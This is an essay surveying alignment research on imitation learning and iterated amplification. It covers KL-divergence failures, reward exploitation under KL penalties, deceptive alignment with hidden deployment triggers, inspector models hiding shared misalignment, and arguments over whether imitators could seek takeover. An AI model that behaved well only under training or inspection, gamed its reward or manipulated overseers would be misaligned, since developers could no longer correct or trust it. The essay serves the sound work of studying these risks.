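In *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, Christiano explains how copying a user can go wrong, even though people hope it will keep an AI from doing anything the user wouldn't do. Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail, and its failures look almost exactly like the person's.

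By most natural measures, the robot that imitates the person best is one that fails every time. If the robot always fails, KL(student‖teacher) is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it has any chance of stacking slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. The ordinary imitation loss, which corresponds to KL(teacher‖student), is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can't reproduce the fast stacking. If we give the robot some tiny fixed chance of stacking fast, this loss becomes finite, but it is still lowest when all the remaining probability goes to failing.

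The user wants the robot to succeed slowly, something the person never does. Christiano concludes that copying doesn't guarantee that the AI will do only what the user would do, and that we shouldn't want such a guarantee. The outcome depends on how the system approximates a target it can't reach.

Christiano later explained that he was mostly thinking of students that imitate an amplified team, where a gap in ability is to be expected. With one person and one robot, such a gap might be bad luck.

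Suppose such a team proves a theorem in ten steps, and the student can follow only the first six. At each of the last four, it can't tell the right continuation from 99 wrong ones. If it spreads its probability evenly over all hundred, its loss is log(100), or 4.6 nats, per step, and it gets all four steps right once in 100 million attempts. Writing "I can't see how to go on" after step six would be far more useful, but the team never wrote that sentence, so training pushes its probability towards zero. The student learns to produce ten lines that look like a proof, though the last four copy only the team's style and not its reasoning, and training doesn't teach the student to mark where the reasoning stops.

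### Two directions of divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and a limited student fails differently depending on which direction the developers minimise. Suppose a team proves theorems in two halves, using either induction or contradiction. It uses induction throughout in 49.5% of its proofs and contradiction throughout in another 49.5%. In the remaining 1% it slips and mixes the two, which produces nonsense. The student can write any of these halves, but when it reaches the second it can't keep track of which strategy it began with. All it can do is choose induction with some probability p, independently in each half. Two possible students compare as follows:

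| Student | Induction | Contradiction | Nonsense | KL(teacher‖student) | KL(student‖teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| p = 0.99 | 98% | 0.01% | 2% | 3.87 | 0.68 |

KL(teacher‖student) is lowest at p = 0.5. It averages over what the teacher does, so it heavily penalises a student that almost never uses one of the teacher's common strategies. The student therefore uses both, and half of its proofs are nonsense. KL(student‖teacher) averages over what the student does, so it penalises output that the teacher would rarely produce. It is lowest near p = 0.99 (or, by symmetry, 0.01), where the student nearly always writes valid proofs but almost never uses one of the strategies.

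Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on the later stages of language model training, calls the first direction, used in the ordinary imitation loss, "mass-covering" and the second "mode-seeking". He explains in *Lecture 10* that developers get the second by having the student write the answers and scoring them with the teacher's probabilities. A living person can't supply those probabilities, so this method needs a model to stand in for the human part of the team.

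The mode-seeking student is clearly better in the proof example, but mode-seeking also produces the robot that always drops its blocks, because the student settles on whichever part of the teacher's behaviour it can reproduce. The behaviour that a mode-seeking student leaves out can matter for safety too. If a team expresses doubt about one answer in ten, and the student can't tell which answers deserve it, a mass-covering student will express doubt about a random tenth of its answers, while a mode-seeking student will hardly ever express any.

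### Is good prediction enough?

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, thought the objection was weaker than it looked. He had proposed to put a group of people in a house with a computer, record what they typed in response to text, images and videos, and train a predictor on the record. Many fast copies of this predictor could then do the group's work. He didn't see why an approximation of ideal Bayesian prediction would fail to do what people want. With too little data or a poor approximation, the imitator might fail as the robot does, but it would still learn whatever human abilities it could. To him, the complaint that we would rather have the robot simply solve the task was a wish for safe and more capable AI in general, and he accepted that such a system would be better than an imitator if somebody found one.

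Cohen could also point to a formal result about predictors that always use the most probable hypothesis given their data. If the true description of the people is among such a predictor's hypotheses, then with enough data its predictions become arbitrarily close to the truth, even about events far in the future.

That addresses the worry about too little data, but not the worry about too little capacity. If the student can't represent the team, the true description isn't among its hypotheses, and the result doesn't apply. Cohen's own proposal largely avoids this problem because its models imitate ordinary people, and the extra power comes from running many of them at high speed. No single model has to reproduce the work of a whole tree, but the proposal also gives up the repeated compression that iterated amplification relies on.

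Wei Dai also questioned how a predictor would use its limited capacity. A reinforcement learner needs to model people only as closely as its task requires, whereas an imitator is trained on everything they do, including their typing errors, biases and the memories an image triggers. Wei Dai saw no obvious way to make the imitator concentrate on people's values and reasoning. Cohen replied that it only has to model people in the situations they will actually face. Hubinger pointed out that developers can give more weight to important examples, and that perfect imitation still achieves the lowest possible loss under that weighting. This helps if developers can tell which examples are important, but the imitator is still trained to copy any typing errors in those examples.

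### Teaching what the student can learn

Another response is to change what the teacher does. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, Christiano proposes a three-player game. Hugh is a person, Arthur is the AI that should learn a task, and Eva is a second AI that sees their work and guesses who did it. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh always completes the task, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's. With the blocks, Hugh would switch to stacking them slowly, which Arthur can copy. Dropping the blocks would then give Arthur away.

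Only Hugh, who chooses how to do the task, tries to affect anything beyond Eva's guess. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she can infer that Hugh probably didn't take it, so Arthur has a reason to avoid such actions.

The method can teach only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, which can be small. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving. Eva also has to be able to tell success from failure, and Hugh has to understand her well enough to know what would look to her like Arthur's work. Cohen thought the proposal came closer to combining the disadvantages of imitation and approval than their advantages.

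Christiano hoped to get from the intersection to higher abilities by amplifying Hugh, but amplification also makes the teacher too strong for the student to copy. He acknowledges this circularity in *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*. When an AI can do a task only by methods that a person can't imitate, he writes, closing the gap is structurally the same problem as reaching superhuman performance.

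Wei Dai suggested a less formal version, in which the overseer simplifies the lesson the way an adult does for a child. The overseer would gradually make the material harder, back off when the model stopped learning, and try another way of doing the task. In the proof example, the team could break step seven into smaller steps. If that didn't help, it could stop after step six and say so, which would finally put the honest answer into the training data. Wei Dai raised the idea with Christiano, who didn't reply on that point. The idea seems sound but incomplete, because someone still has to find out what the student can't follow, and the imitation loss alone doesn't show whether an error is in the reasoning or the wording.

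### Approval in place of imitation

Christiano's answer to the robot problem in the Arbital essay is to fall back on maximisation, for example by training the AI to earn a high score from someone who rates its actions. The robot then has an incentive to stack slowly. Similarly, a student that stops after six valid steps can score higher than one that adds four made-up ones, if the overseer notices they are made up. When an amplified overseer rates the actions, this is approval-based amplification.

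Christiano and Ought both moved from imitation towards approval. Wei Dai later summarised their reasons as he understood them, mostly from an email conversation with Christiano, Saunders and Hubinger. Christiano's main reason was that once the overseer is more capable than any model training can produce, approximating HCH "as closely as possible" gives bad results unless closeness is defined in a rather sophisticated way. Saunders added that approval is easier to test with people, because of the size of the trees and because experts who know the whole tree are available to judge. Saunders still leaned towards using imitation where possible. He also believed that approval could be safe, as Christiano presumably did, but he hadn't yet written out the full argument.

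Hubinger disagrees about safety. He asks whether a training objective is aligned "at optimum", meaning that every model with the best possible score is at least trying to do what we want. The best model under imitation behaves like HCH, but we don't know what the best model under approval does. Its overseer gets help from models trained to win approval, whose overseers had help from earlier such models, so the result is a tree of people with approval-trained models between them. If people can be manipulated into approving, as Hubinger thinks very likely, a student that searches for the most highly rated answers will find manipulative ones.

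Overseers could write their own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes to it. Hubinger doubts this would work, since reading the model's answer might change how they rate it.

Saunders also thought imitation was probably safer, but he saw less difference between the two. Many problems may be impossible to solve without searching for an answer that scores well, and if the people in an imitative tree run such a search themselves, the danger returns. Christiano thinks a competitive system must be able to search over many actions for the best one, so developers will have to repair the overseer's weaknesses in any case. A critic replied that a search run by the overseer is likely to be safer than one built into the training, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to consider and which to avoid generating. Saunders also suggested restrictions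 on approval, such as a sceptical judge who quickly rejects anything they don't understand.

Much of this disagreement arises because Hubinger's guarantee concerns a student that imitates perfectly, while Christiano's objection concerns one that can't. We can infer little from the guarantee about an imperfect student, since the robot that always fails is also doing its best to imitate. Hubinger has proposed mixing imitation with a reward for winning debates between copies of the amplified model, then gradually reducing the weight on that reward to zero. HCH would then still be the optimum. But if the student can't represent HCH, removing the reward at the end of training brings the original problem back.

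### Limiting the drift from an imitator

An obvious compromise is to reward approval while penalising the student for moving too far from an imitator. Christiano mentioned this option and called it tricky but maybe helpful. If r(a) is the reward for answer a, B(a) is the probability that the imitator gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the student maximises

average r − β · KL(student‖imitator)

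Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this amounts to matching a reweighted version of the imitator. The best student gives answer a with probability

B(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer that the imitator never gives stays at zero however high its reward, which is why the compromise looks safe. Rare answers have much less protection. If the imitator gives some answer once in a thousand times, its reward is 1 higher than that of all the others, and β is 0.1, the reweighting multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The student then gives that answer 96% of the time.

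How much this matters depends on what a good imitator does rarely and what it never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an ideal Bayesian imitator rules out far too little. (The first author is the same Michael Cohen who had defended prediction.)

They first point out that good imitation keeps KL(trusted person‖imitator) small and the penalty keeps KL(student‖imitator) small, but neither limits KL(student‖trusted person). Suppose a person never presses a certain button and the imitator presses it 0.5% of the time. The first divergence is about 0.005 nats. A student identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button and the person never does.

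Their main theorem shows how a student can exploit this. Their imitator weighs every computable hypothesis about the people it copies, halving a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit of program length. Any such hypothesis can be altered to predict that, if some event E happens, the people will start searching for actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. Until E happens, the altered hypothesis makes the same predictions as the original, so data can't lower its weight relative to the original's. If the alteration adds Δ bits to the program, the altered hypothesis keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. When E happens, the imitator must therefore assign that much probability to the reward-maximising behaviour, even if the people would never behave that way. The student can then adopt this behaviour for a total penalty of about Δ bits.

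Because the student incurs that penalty only once, the length of the task hardly matters. If Δ were 200 bits, the penalty for the switch would be about 139 nats, or 0.00014 nats per word over a million words. More training data helps very little, since it only makes the simplest event that hasn't yet happened slightly more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

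Cohen and colleagues also tried a modest version with a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, as the imitator. An agent trained from it played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral played the pupil, and the agent earned more reward when a small sentiment model rated the pupil's replies as more positive. They gave the agent a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of its nats at the start, and staying silent after that used very few. With 10 nats, it used almost all of them moving towards the same behaviour and partly succeeded.

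GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can commit to behaviour that the imitator shows about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

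This is decent evidence that a small total budget can allow a large change in behaviour. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, as the researchers acknowledge, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward. The reward was also much cruder than the judgment of an amplified overseer, who would presumably notice a teacher who never speaks, though an answer whose faults the overseer can't see is a harder case.

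### A more cautious imitator, and the limits of the penalty

Cohen and colleagues propose to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action 30%, 25% and 0%, it gets 0%. The probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A system that stays close to it is then guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person.

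The method rests on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time. The requests therefore become rarer, though they may do so slowly. A probability that falls as t^−0.4 satisfies the condition and still means about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

Iterated amplification has the further drawback that the "person" giving help is a whole team. The guarantee also requires the imitator's hypotheses to include the true one, and they don't when the team is beyond the student's capacity. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it.

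In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another argued that rewards generalise to new situations better than behaviour does, because you can recognise that an AI has won at chess or cured malaria even if you would never have taken the same steps. Cohen and colleagues accept a version of this and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic. A third reader suggested requiring the output to look normal both word by word and in summary, since a strange conversation might look much stranger once summarised. An answer to the forum question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* describes the same weakness, arguing that the penalty keeps individual sentences natural but hardly constrains long-term plans, so a model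 can write beautiful paragraphs that lead to the conclusion that it should cheat.

The penalty's protection against errors in the reward also depends on how common extreme errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, whose extremes are much more common. Suppose the chance that an answer's reward is too high by more than x is 1/x². A student can then produce answers overrated by a million 1% of the time while diverging from the model it started from by only about 0.2 nats, and its average reward rises by 10,000. If the chance is e^−x instead, the same change requires a divergence of about 10,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors a student can earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the model it started from. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed,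 but they warn that future rewards may not be.

Many developers have stopped using the penalty. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with one. Lambert reports that several recipes from 2026 leave it out, including those for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models. One team he worked with found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they dropped it.

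### How errors grow over a long task

So far a student's answer has been a single choice. In a longer task, each step depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can put the student in a situation that the teacher never demonstrated. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if the student errs at a rate e per step when it continues from the teacher's own work, plain copying can lead to up to eT² additional mistakes over T steps. The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a mistake may happen at any of T steps and spoil up to T steps afterwards.

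*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an exact formula for the average number of mistakes a student makes in one bad case. Each output is a yes or a no that depends on the previous one, so a slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip reverses it. With an error rate of 0.1%, the student makes 4.7 mistakes on average over 100 steps, and 284 over 1,000.

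Their remedy, called DAgger, trains the student on its own attempts. The student does the task, the teacher says what they would have done in each situation the student reached, and developers add these corrections to the training data and repeat the process. The bound then falls to ueT, where u is how many mistakes one wrong step adds if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When a teacher can recover quickly, u is around 1, and an error rate of 0.1% leads to about 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps and one over 1,000. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

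This suits iterated amplification quite well. A team could read the student's proof through its false seventh step and write what should come next, which might be "step seven is wrong". The student would learn how the team responds to the kind of mistake the student makes, which would never appear in the team's own proofs. But the team has to recognise the mistake, and reviewing many flawed attempts takes more human time than collecting good answers once.

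The case for interactive correction looked weaker after Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed the ordinary imitation loss more carefully in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Earlier proofs counted errors step by step, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the chance that a student departs from a deterministic teacher anywhere in the whole sequence. When the student uses the same parameters at every step, this bound depends on the number of demonstrations and the variety of possible students, and it needn't grow with the number of steps, T. Plain copying then has a loss that grows at most linearly with T, or not at all if the total reward for the task is fixed. They show that interactive correction can't improve on this without further assumptions.

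Suppose developers use 10,000 demonstrations to choose among a million possible students. The result guarantees with 99% confidence that the chosen student's average quality will be at most about 0.06 below the teacher's on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

But Foster and colleagues assume that one of the possible students matches the teacher exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, citing distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as one case where it fails. They measure the difference between two distributions by squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 2. Even if some possible student is within ε² of the teacher, ordinary copying over T steps may produce one whose distance is of order ε²T. With ε² = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, that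 distance is about 0.1, a thousand times that of the best possible student.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that sums a loss over individual steps can suffer from this factor of T, even if the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. A method that compares whole sequences could avoid it in principle, but they show that even for a simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can do much better, given a standard assumption from cryptography. These are worst-case results, and a particular student may do far better. Still, the reassuring result applies to a student that can match its teacher, and iterated amplification keeps making the teacher harder to match.

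### When each teacher contains the last student

The earlier calculation of how voting holds errors down over the generations left out the errors that each round of copying adds. Suppose that a share b of a student's answers are bad by the standard of the ideal tree, that copying adds a further share d in each round, and that g measures how strongly bad answers from the helpers affect the team. Then, roughly,

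next b = g · b + d

If the person makes ten calls, accepts every reply and needs all of them to be right, g is close to 10. If she catches most of the bad replies, by voting or otherwise, g can be below 1. If d is 2% and g is 0.5, the share of bad answers never exceeds 4%. With the same d, the share reaches 20% after ten rounds if g is 1, and 98% after eight rounds if g is 1.5.

The calculation is optimistic because it treats d as constant. The team becomes more capable each round, so d will rise unless the students become more capable too. Developers can build larger students, but they may not be able to tell from the training loss when they need to, because it compares each student only with the latest team. If the person accepts a false seventh step from a helper and passes it on, that step becomes part of the next target, and a student that reproduces it gets a low loss. Since KL divergence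 doesn't obey the triangle inequality, ten small divergences in a row don't ensure that the tenth student is close to the first team.

If the team instead teaches only what the student can learn, progress should eventually stop. The team may be able to do better, but only in ways the student can't copy. This failure is much safer, because people would still have a system that does what it was shown, though it would be less capable than they hoped.

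Limiting drift requires choosing which imitator the student must stay close to. If each student has to stay close to an imitator of the latest team, the limit starts afresh in every generation and inherits any errors the team has picked up. If every student has to stay close to the first imitator, the anchor is a real person, but the limit blocks much of the progress the scheme is meant to produce. A student that always gives an answer the imitator gives with probability q has drifted log(1/q) nats from the imitator. Ten nats were enough for Mixtral to drift towards silence, yet a ten-nat limit would forbid a student from settling on any answer that the first imitator gives less than once in 22,000 attempts. Someone with one hour would surely give a good answer to a question that takes 1,111 hours of work less often than that.

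## Arguments over whether a good imitator can have goals of its own

When a student can't match the team it learns from, its answers differ from the team's, which gives developers some evidence of the problem. But if a student matches the team on every training question, developers can't tell from the imitation loss whether it reaches its answers as the team does or by some other procedure that has produced the same answers so far. The worry is that this other procedure is a search for ways to reach some goal other than answering as the team would.

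### Why copying people might produce a planner

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argued that imitating people is especially likely to produce a model with goals of its own. Human decisions involve planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations will copy them best by learning to plan. But it probably won't learn to plan exactly as people do, and a planner that is slightly off might seek money, influence or computing power, because these help with almost any goal.

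One of his examples is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead. A model imitating this person might learn to plan without the limit, since that is presumably simpler. If the person plans a week ahead and every task in the training data takes less than a week, the model and the person may give the same answers throughout training. They might first differ on a task that takes a month.

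Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, since small mistakes in imitation might be harmless and developers could choose kinds of model that don't plan. A commenter gave a stronger reason not to worry. If a simple, powerful planner would try to take over the world in pursuit of almost any goal, then the hypothesis that a person is such a planner predicts behaviour that nobody has seen, and a good predictor drops it immediately. Human-like planning with slightly wrong aims could still survive.

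Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was thinking of neural networks rather than ideal predictors. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and it would be dangerous in between. A model at that stage should predict people badly, though, so the problem would show up in its loss unless it had already learned how to behave during training.

Hubinger and colleagues examine that exception in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Developers choose the training objective, but if training produces a learned optimiser, they can't directly choose the optimiser's goal. The paper calls the task of making the two agree the inner alignment problem. In deceptive alignment, the model has a goal of its own and understands that it is in training. It gives the answers that training rewards because training would otherwise change its parameters,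 and with them its goal, and it pursues that goal once it is in use. A deceptive imitator would copy the team faithfully until then, so ordinary tests of its answers wouldn't expose it.

### The exchange over Bob

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger, writing as evhub, proposed a plan that begins with a theory of safe imitators. He claimed that some fairly simple kinds of agent can have the goal of imitating something safe and pursue that goal safely. Yudkowsky compared this step to belling the cat, since the other steps only described what one could do afterwards.

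Edouard Harris, a commenter, restated the dispute using a hypothetical man called Bob, who is clever and wants the best for humanity. If we could copy Bob's brain into software and run it a million times faster, he could do a million years of thinking each year. We can't copy his brain, but perhaps we could train a model to respond as he does and speed up the model instead. Harris supposed Yudkowsky would object that nobody could find a Bob trustworthy enough.

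Yudkowsky's actual objection was to the copying. He expected the world to end many years before anyone could make copies of Bob faithful enough to do the work of an army of Bobs. He thought the copies available before then would be imperfect and would kill everyone if scaled up to vast amounts of work. Harris asked whether this would hold even if the errors were random, and whether making copies accurate enough to avoid the problem would already amount to building very advanced AI the hard way, years after somebody else had done it the easy way. Yudkowsky said this was closer to his view. He added that sufficiently complicated work would eventually break even a faithful Bob, but he expected HCH schemes to fail long before that.

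Hubinger agreed with the objection as it applies to plain imitation. He wrote that if all we know about a model is that it behaves much like Bob, it clearly isn't safe to amplify and probably isn't safe even to train. He thought such a model was most likely a learned optimiser whose goal happens to produce Bob-like behaviour. The remaining disagreement is about whether developers can get a model that is actually trying to imitate, and whether that model would be safe.

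Even a sincere imitator might be dangerous, because it could take over other people's computers to get the computing power to imitate Bob better. Hubinger's answer is to require that a model choose its output by closeness to HCH and never by the output's consequences, a condition he calls myopia. A myopic model can still use all its abilities, including long-range planning, to work out what HCH would answer. Hubinger thinks it would have no reason to deceive anyone, but he accepts that he needs further conditions, for instance to stop it from building agents that aren't myopic.

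Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. If the system designs a machine that has to work for days in the physical world, something in the system has to reason about those days, whatever one calls the parts. Another commenter, dxu, trying to represent Yudkowsky's view, argued that an imitator that fully copies a far-sighted process also copies any deception in it, while one that doesn't fully copy it probably loses the useful abilities as well. Hubinger replied that developers should therefore imitate only processes that aren't deceptive. They can't run such a process directly because HCH is far too inefficient.

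That reply is consistent, but it means myopia protects against less than it first appears to. Myopia is meant to stop the student from adding its own aims, and it does nothing about bad aims in the tree. Since Hubinger also expects HCH to be too weak for the most ambitious tasks, developers would need more powerful targets, and each would need its own safety argument.

### Inspecting the student during training

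In his 2020 overview, Hubinger described two ways to check how a student thinks. In one, "intermittent oversight", developers train the student by imitation, and the amplified team inspects it whenever the developers update the model that the person consults. The team examines the student's internal workings with transparency tools and searches for inputs on which the student misbehaves. It has to catch deception early, because a student that is already deceptive may try to hide it.

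With "relaxed adversarial training", the team's verdict becomes part of the loss. If λ sets how much the verdict counts, the student minimises

imitation loss + λ · (the team's estimate of the probability of catastrophe)

This could push the student away from deception before it begins, but it could also teach the student to pass the inspection without being safe, for example by making its workings harder to read. In both versions, Hubinger suggests the team look for myopia, which he hopes is easier to verify than the absence of deception.

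A search for inputs that make the student misbehave can fail. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, in which Hubinger develops an idea of Christiano's, uses RSA-2048 as its main example, a huge number whose prime factors nobody has found. A deceptive student could behave well until it sees those factors. No tester can write that input, but someone may publish the factors while the student is in use.

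Christiano's solution is to let the searcher describe a situation without producing it, as in "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". The team then estimates

P(the situation arises in use) · P(the student misbehaves if it arises)

If the team puts the first probability at 20% and the second at 90%, the penalty is 18%. But the team can't estimate the second probability by trying the input out, so it has to understand the student well enough to predict what the student would do.

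Testing more answers is a poor substitute for that understanding. Suppose a student gives n answers in training, all acceptable, the questions in use come from the same source, and every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one unacceptable answer among the next m is then m/(n + m + 1). After a million acceptable answers, that chance is about 1% for the next 10,000 answers but 91% for the next ten million. The risk is higher if the student is deceptive, because it looks for signs that training is over, and today's date may be enough to tell it.

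The inspectors are also copies of the model, so they may share its faults. One reader of Hubinger's overview imagined a student that suddenly realises its goals differ from the person's and decides to hide this. When the person asks the previous model to inspect the student, that model may realise the same thing about itself and also decide to hide it. In *Relaxed adversarial training*, Hubinger suggests inspecting often and using an older version that people already trust. If that version finds a problem, it can search the saved stages of training for the point where the problem began, and developers can retrain from just before it.

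This would work only if no model can become good at deceiving the older version between inspections. *Relaxed adversarial training* also mentions models that aren't deceptive yet but would become so with more time to think, which amplification gives them. A student that passes inspection on single questions will later help with much longer chains of reasoning, so the team would have to predict its behaviour there too.

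### The tools this would require

The scheme therefore depends on transparency tools that can show what a network is computing and why, even when the network has an incentive to mislead them. Behavioural tests can't replace these tools. *Giving AIs safe motivations* explains that the only direct way to test whether an advanced AI would refuse a chance to take control is to give it a real one, and if the AI takes control, people may be unable to try again.

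*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI in June 2026, describes tools that fall well short of this. It says current approaches still rely mainly on black-box monitoring, which tracks a model's behaviour without examining its internals. This requires a trusted monitor capable enough to supervise the model, and the monitor can't detect knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. White-box tools, which read the model's internal representations, could do better. FAR.AI calls its early results on their robustness to adversarial pressure promising, but says the area needs much more research.

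Iterated amplification could in principle supply the capable monitor, since the amplified overseer is meant to do that job. But the overseer would also need a white-box tool that stays reliable when developers train a student against the tool's outputs over many generations. Early results with lie detectors don't show that they would stay reliable under such training. FAR.AI also asks developers to be more open about how they detect deception, so outsiders may not know how good the best tools are.

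### The case that imitators are safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Michael Cohen and Google DeepMind's Marcus Hutter reject the premise that imitators need such scrutiny to avoid causing human extinction. Cohen had earlier defended prediction against Christiano's robot example. A preprint of the paper was circulating by April 2024.

Cohen and Hutter argue in their preprint that an AI that took control of humanity and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. Cohen and Hutter think an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. In their view, anyone who predicts otherwise is predicting that a powerful optimisation process will miss its target badly, and so needs to make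 every step of their story plausible. They then examine six such stories and try to show where each one fails.

When Grilo (2024) shared the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called Matthew agreed with its conclusion but thought the basic argument weak. He wrote that the reason people have never taken over the world is that they couldn't, so we can't learn from history what someone would do if they could. He thinks imitators are probably safe because they won't be that powerful. Grilo answered that very few people would want ten trillion dollars without broad consent from others. Matthew said he would be surprised if fewer than one in ten did.

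Matthew is right that either inability or unwillingness could explain the record. His objection is weaker against Cohen and Hutter's second premise, that hardly anyone would accept extinction, because that premise is about what people want. But it only covers extinction, and a person who seized power might do great harm without causing that.

### A planner that directs the imitator's attention

One of the six stories comes from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. Predicting well may require deciding what to think about next, so a very good predictor may contain a part that makes these decisions in pursuit of accuracy. Control over humanity makes most goals easier to reach, so this part tries to gain that control.

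Cohen and Hutter answer by considering what the attention-directing part would believe about its own actions. Any planner needs a model of what its actions cause. One possible model covers only the current computation, where directing attention to a particular place makes the prediction more accurate. Another includes effects on the outside world through the physical computer. Both models fit everything the part has observed, because none of its actions has ever visibly affected anything outside the computation before it ended. Computers are built to prevent such effects, and a planner that doesn't know about them has no reason to look for them.

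Cohen and Hutter argue that the planner should adopt the narrower model because it is also simpler. One objection is that the planner must already understand the Earth, including the computer, in order to predict people. They reply that a description of the Earth covers only what the planner actually does. To choose between actions, the planner also needs to know what would happen if it did something else. Adding that link between possible actions and the outside world always makes the model more complicated.

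This is a good answer to the 2008 story, in which the planner's only goal is to make its current prediction accurate. The answer assumes that no effects of the planner's actions return to it from outside.

### A hidden planner that waits

Cohen and Hutter begin their reply to deceptive alignment by objecting to how people cite the 2019 paper. "Risks from Learned Optimization" claims only that deceptive alignment might occur, and its examples concern reinforcement learning. Hubinger says the argument covers any kind of training, including imitation, but Cohen and Hutter don't think the paper shows this.

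They then question the beliefs that the deceptive planner needs. It has to believe that it lives in a program on a computer on Earth, that its answers in training affect how its parameters change, and that its answers in deployment affect the world. But training favours a planner only for helping with the current prediction, and nothing that happens after the computation ends matters for that. The planner also needs a view about which future system counts as "itself", which physics alone can't settle. A planner with all these beliefs is therefore more complicated, and less likely to arise, than the story suggests.

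Their other objection is that the planner couldn't protect itself from training. To survive training, the network must contain a part that works out what a person would do, and during training the hidden planner only has to approve that part's answer. "A rock could do that," they write. Training should therefore replace the planner with something that always approves, or reuse its parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The planner can't prevent this, because choosing whether to approve gives it almost no control over how training adjusts a huge number of parameters.

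If the planner and the imitating part share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the planner's separate purpose to fade. They compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If developers stop training it on recordings, it gradually gets worse at naming artists. They don't consider any of this conclusive, since it depends on how future models are built.

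The objection is stronger in distillation than in general, because a student that has to compress a whole team's work has little capacity for a planner that only approves the imitation. It is weaker if the planner helps to produce the imitation, as in the kind of model Hubinger has in mind. Removing the planner would then make the imitation worse, so training would tend to keep it and would need to correct only its goal. But the imitation loss cannot correct a goal that leads to perfect copying throughout training.

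Cohen and Hutter deal with the other four stories more quickly:

- Christiano suggested that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will later insert harmful "mistakes". Cohen and Hutter answer that the same hypothesis without the beings is simpler. (Christiano himself thinks only that the argument might apply to the systems we end up building.)
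- They answer Krueger by pointing out that a predictor has to explain all its data. A model that treats people as human planners in most situations and as perfect planners in a few would be needlessly complicated, and no person has ever planned perfectly in the sense of taking over the world just to be sure.
- Gwern Branwen wrote a story in which an AI comes to see its own past as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the plot. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe a takeover in a story but can't write a plan that would work in reality.
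- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that an imitator of human reasoning must contain the ability to reason about means and ends. They agree, but say that such a routine merely outputs a plan for the goal it receives, and nothing inside the imitator carries the plan out.

### From one person to a team of copies

Cohen and Hutter discuss imitators of ordinary humans and don't consider iterated amplification, so whether their argument covers its later generations is a matter of extrapolation. The argument applies directly to the first generation, because the student copies a person. From the second generation on, the student copies a person who may have thousands of copies of a model available, and no such person has existed before.

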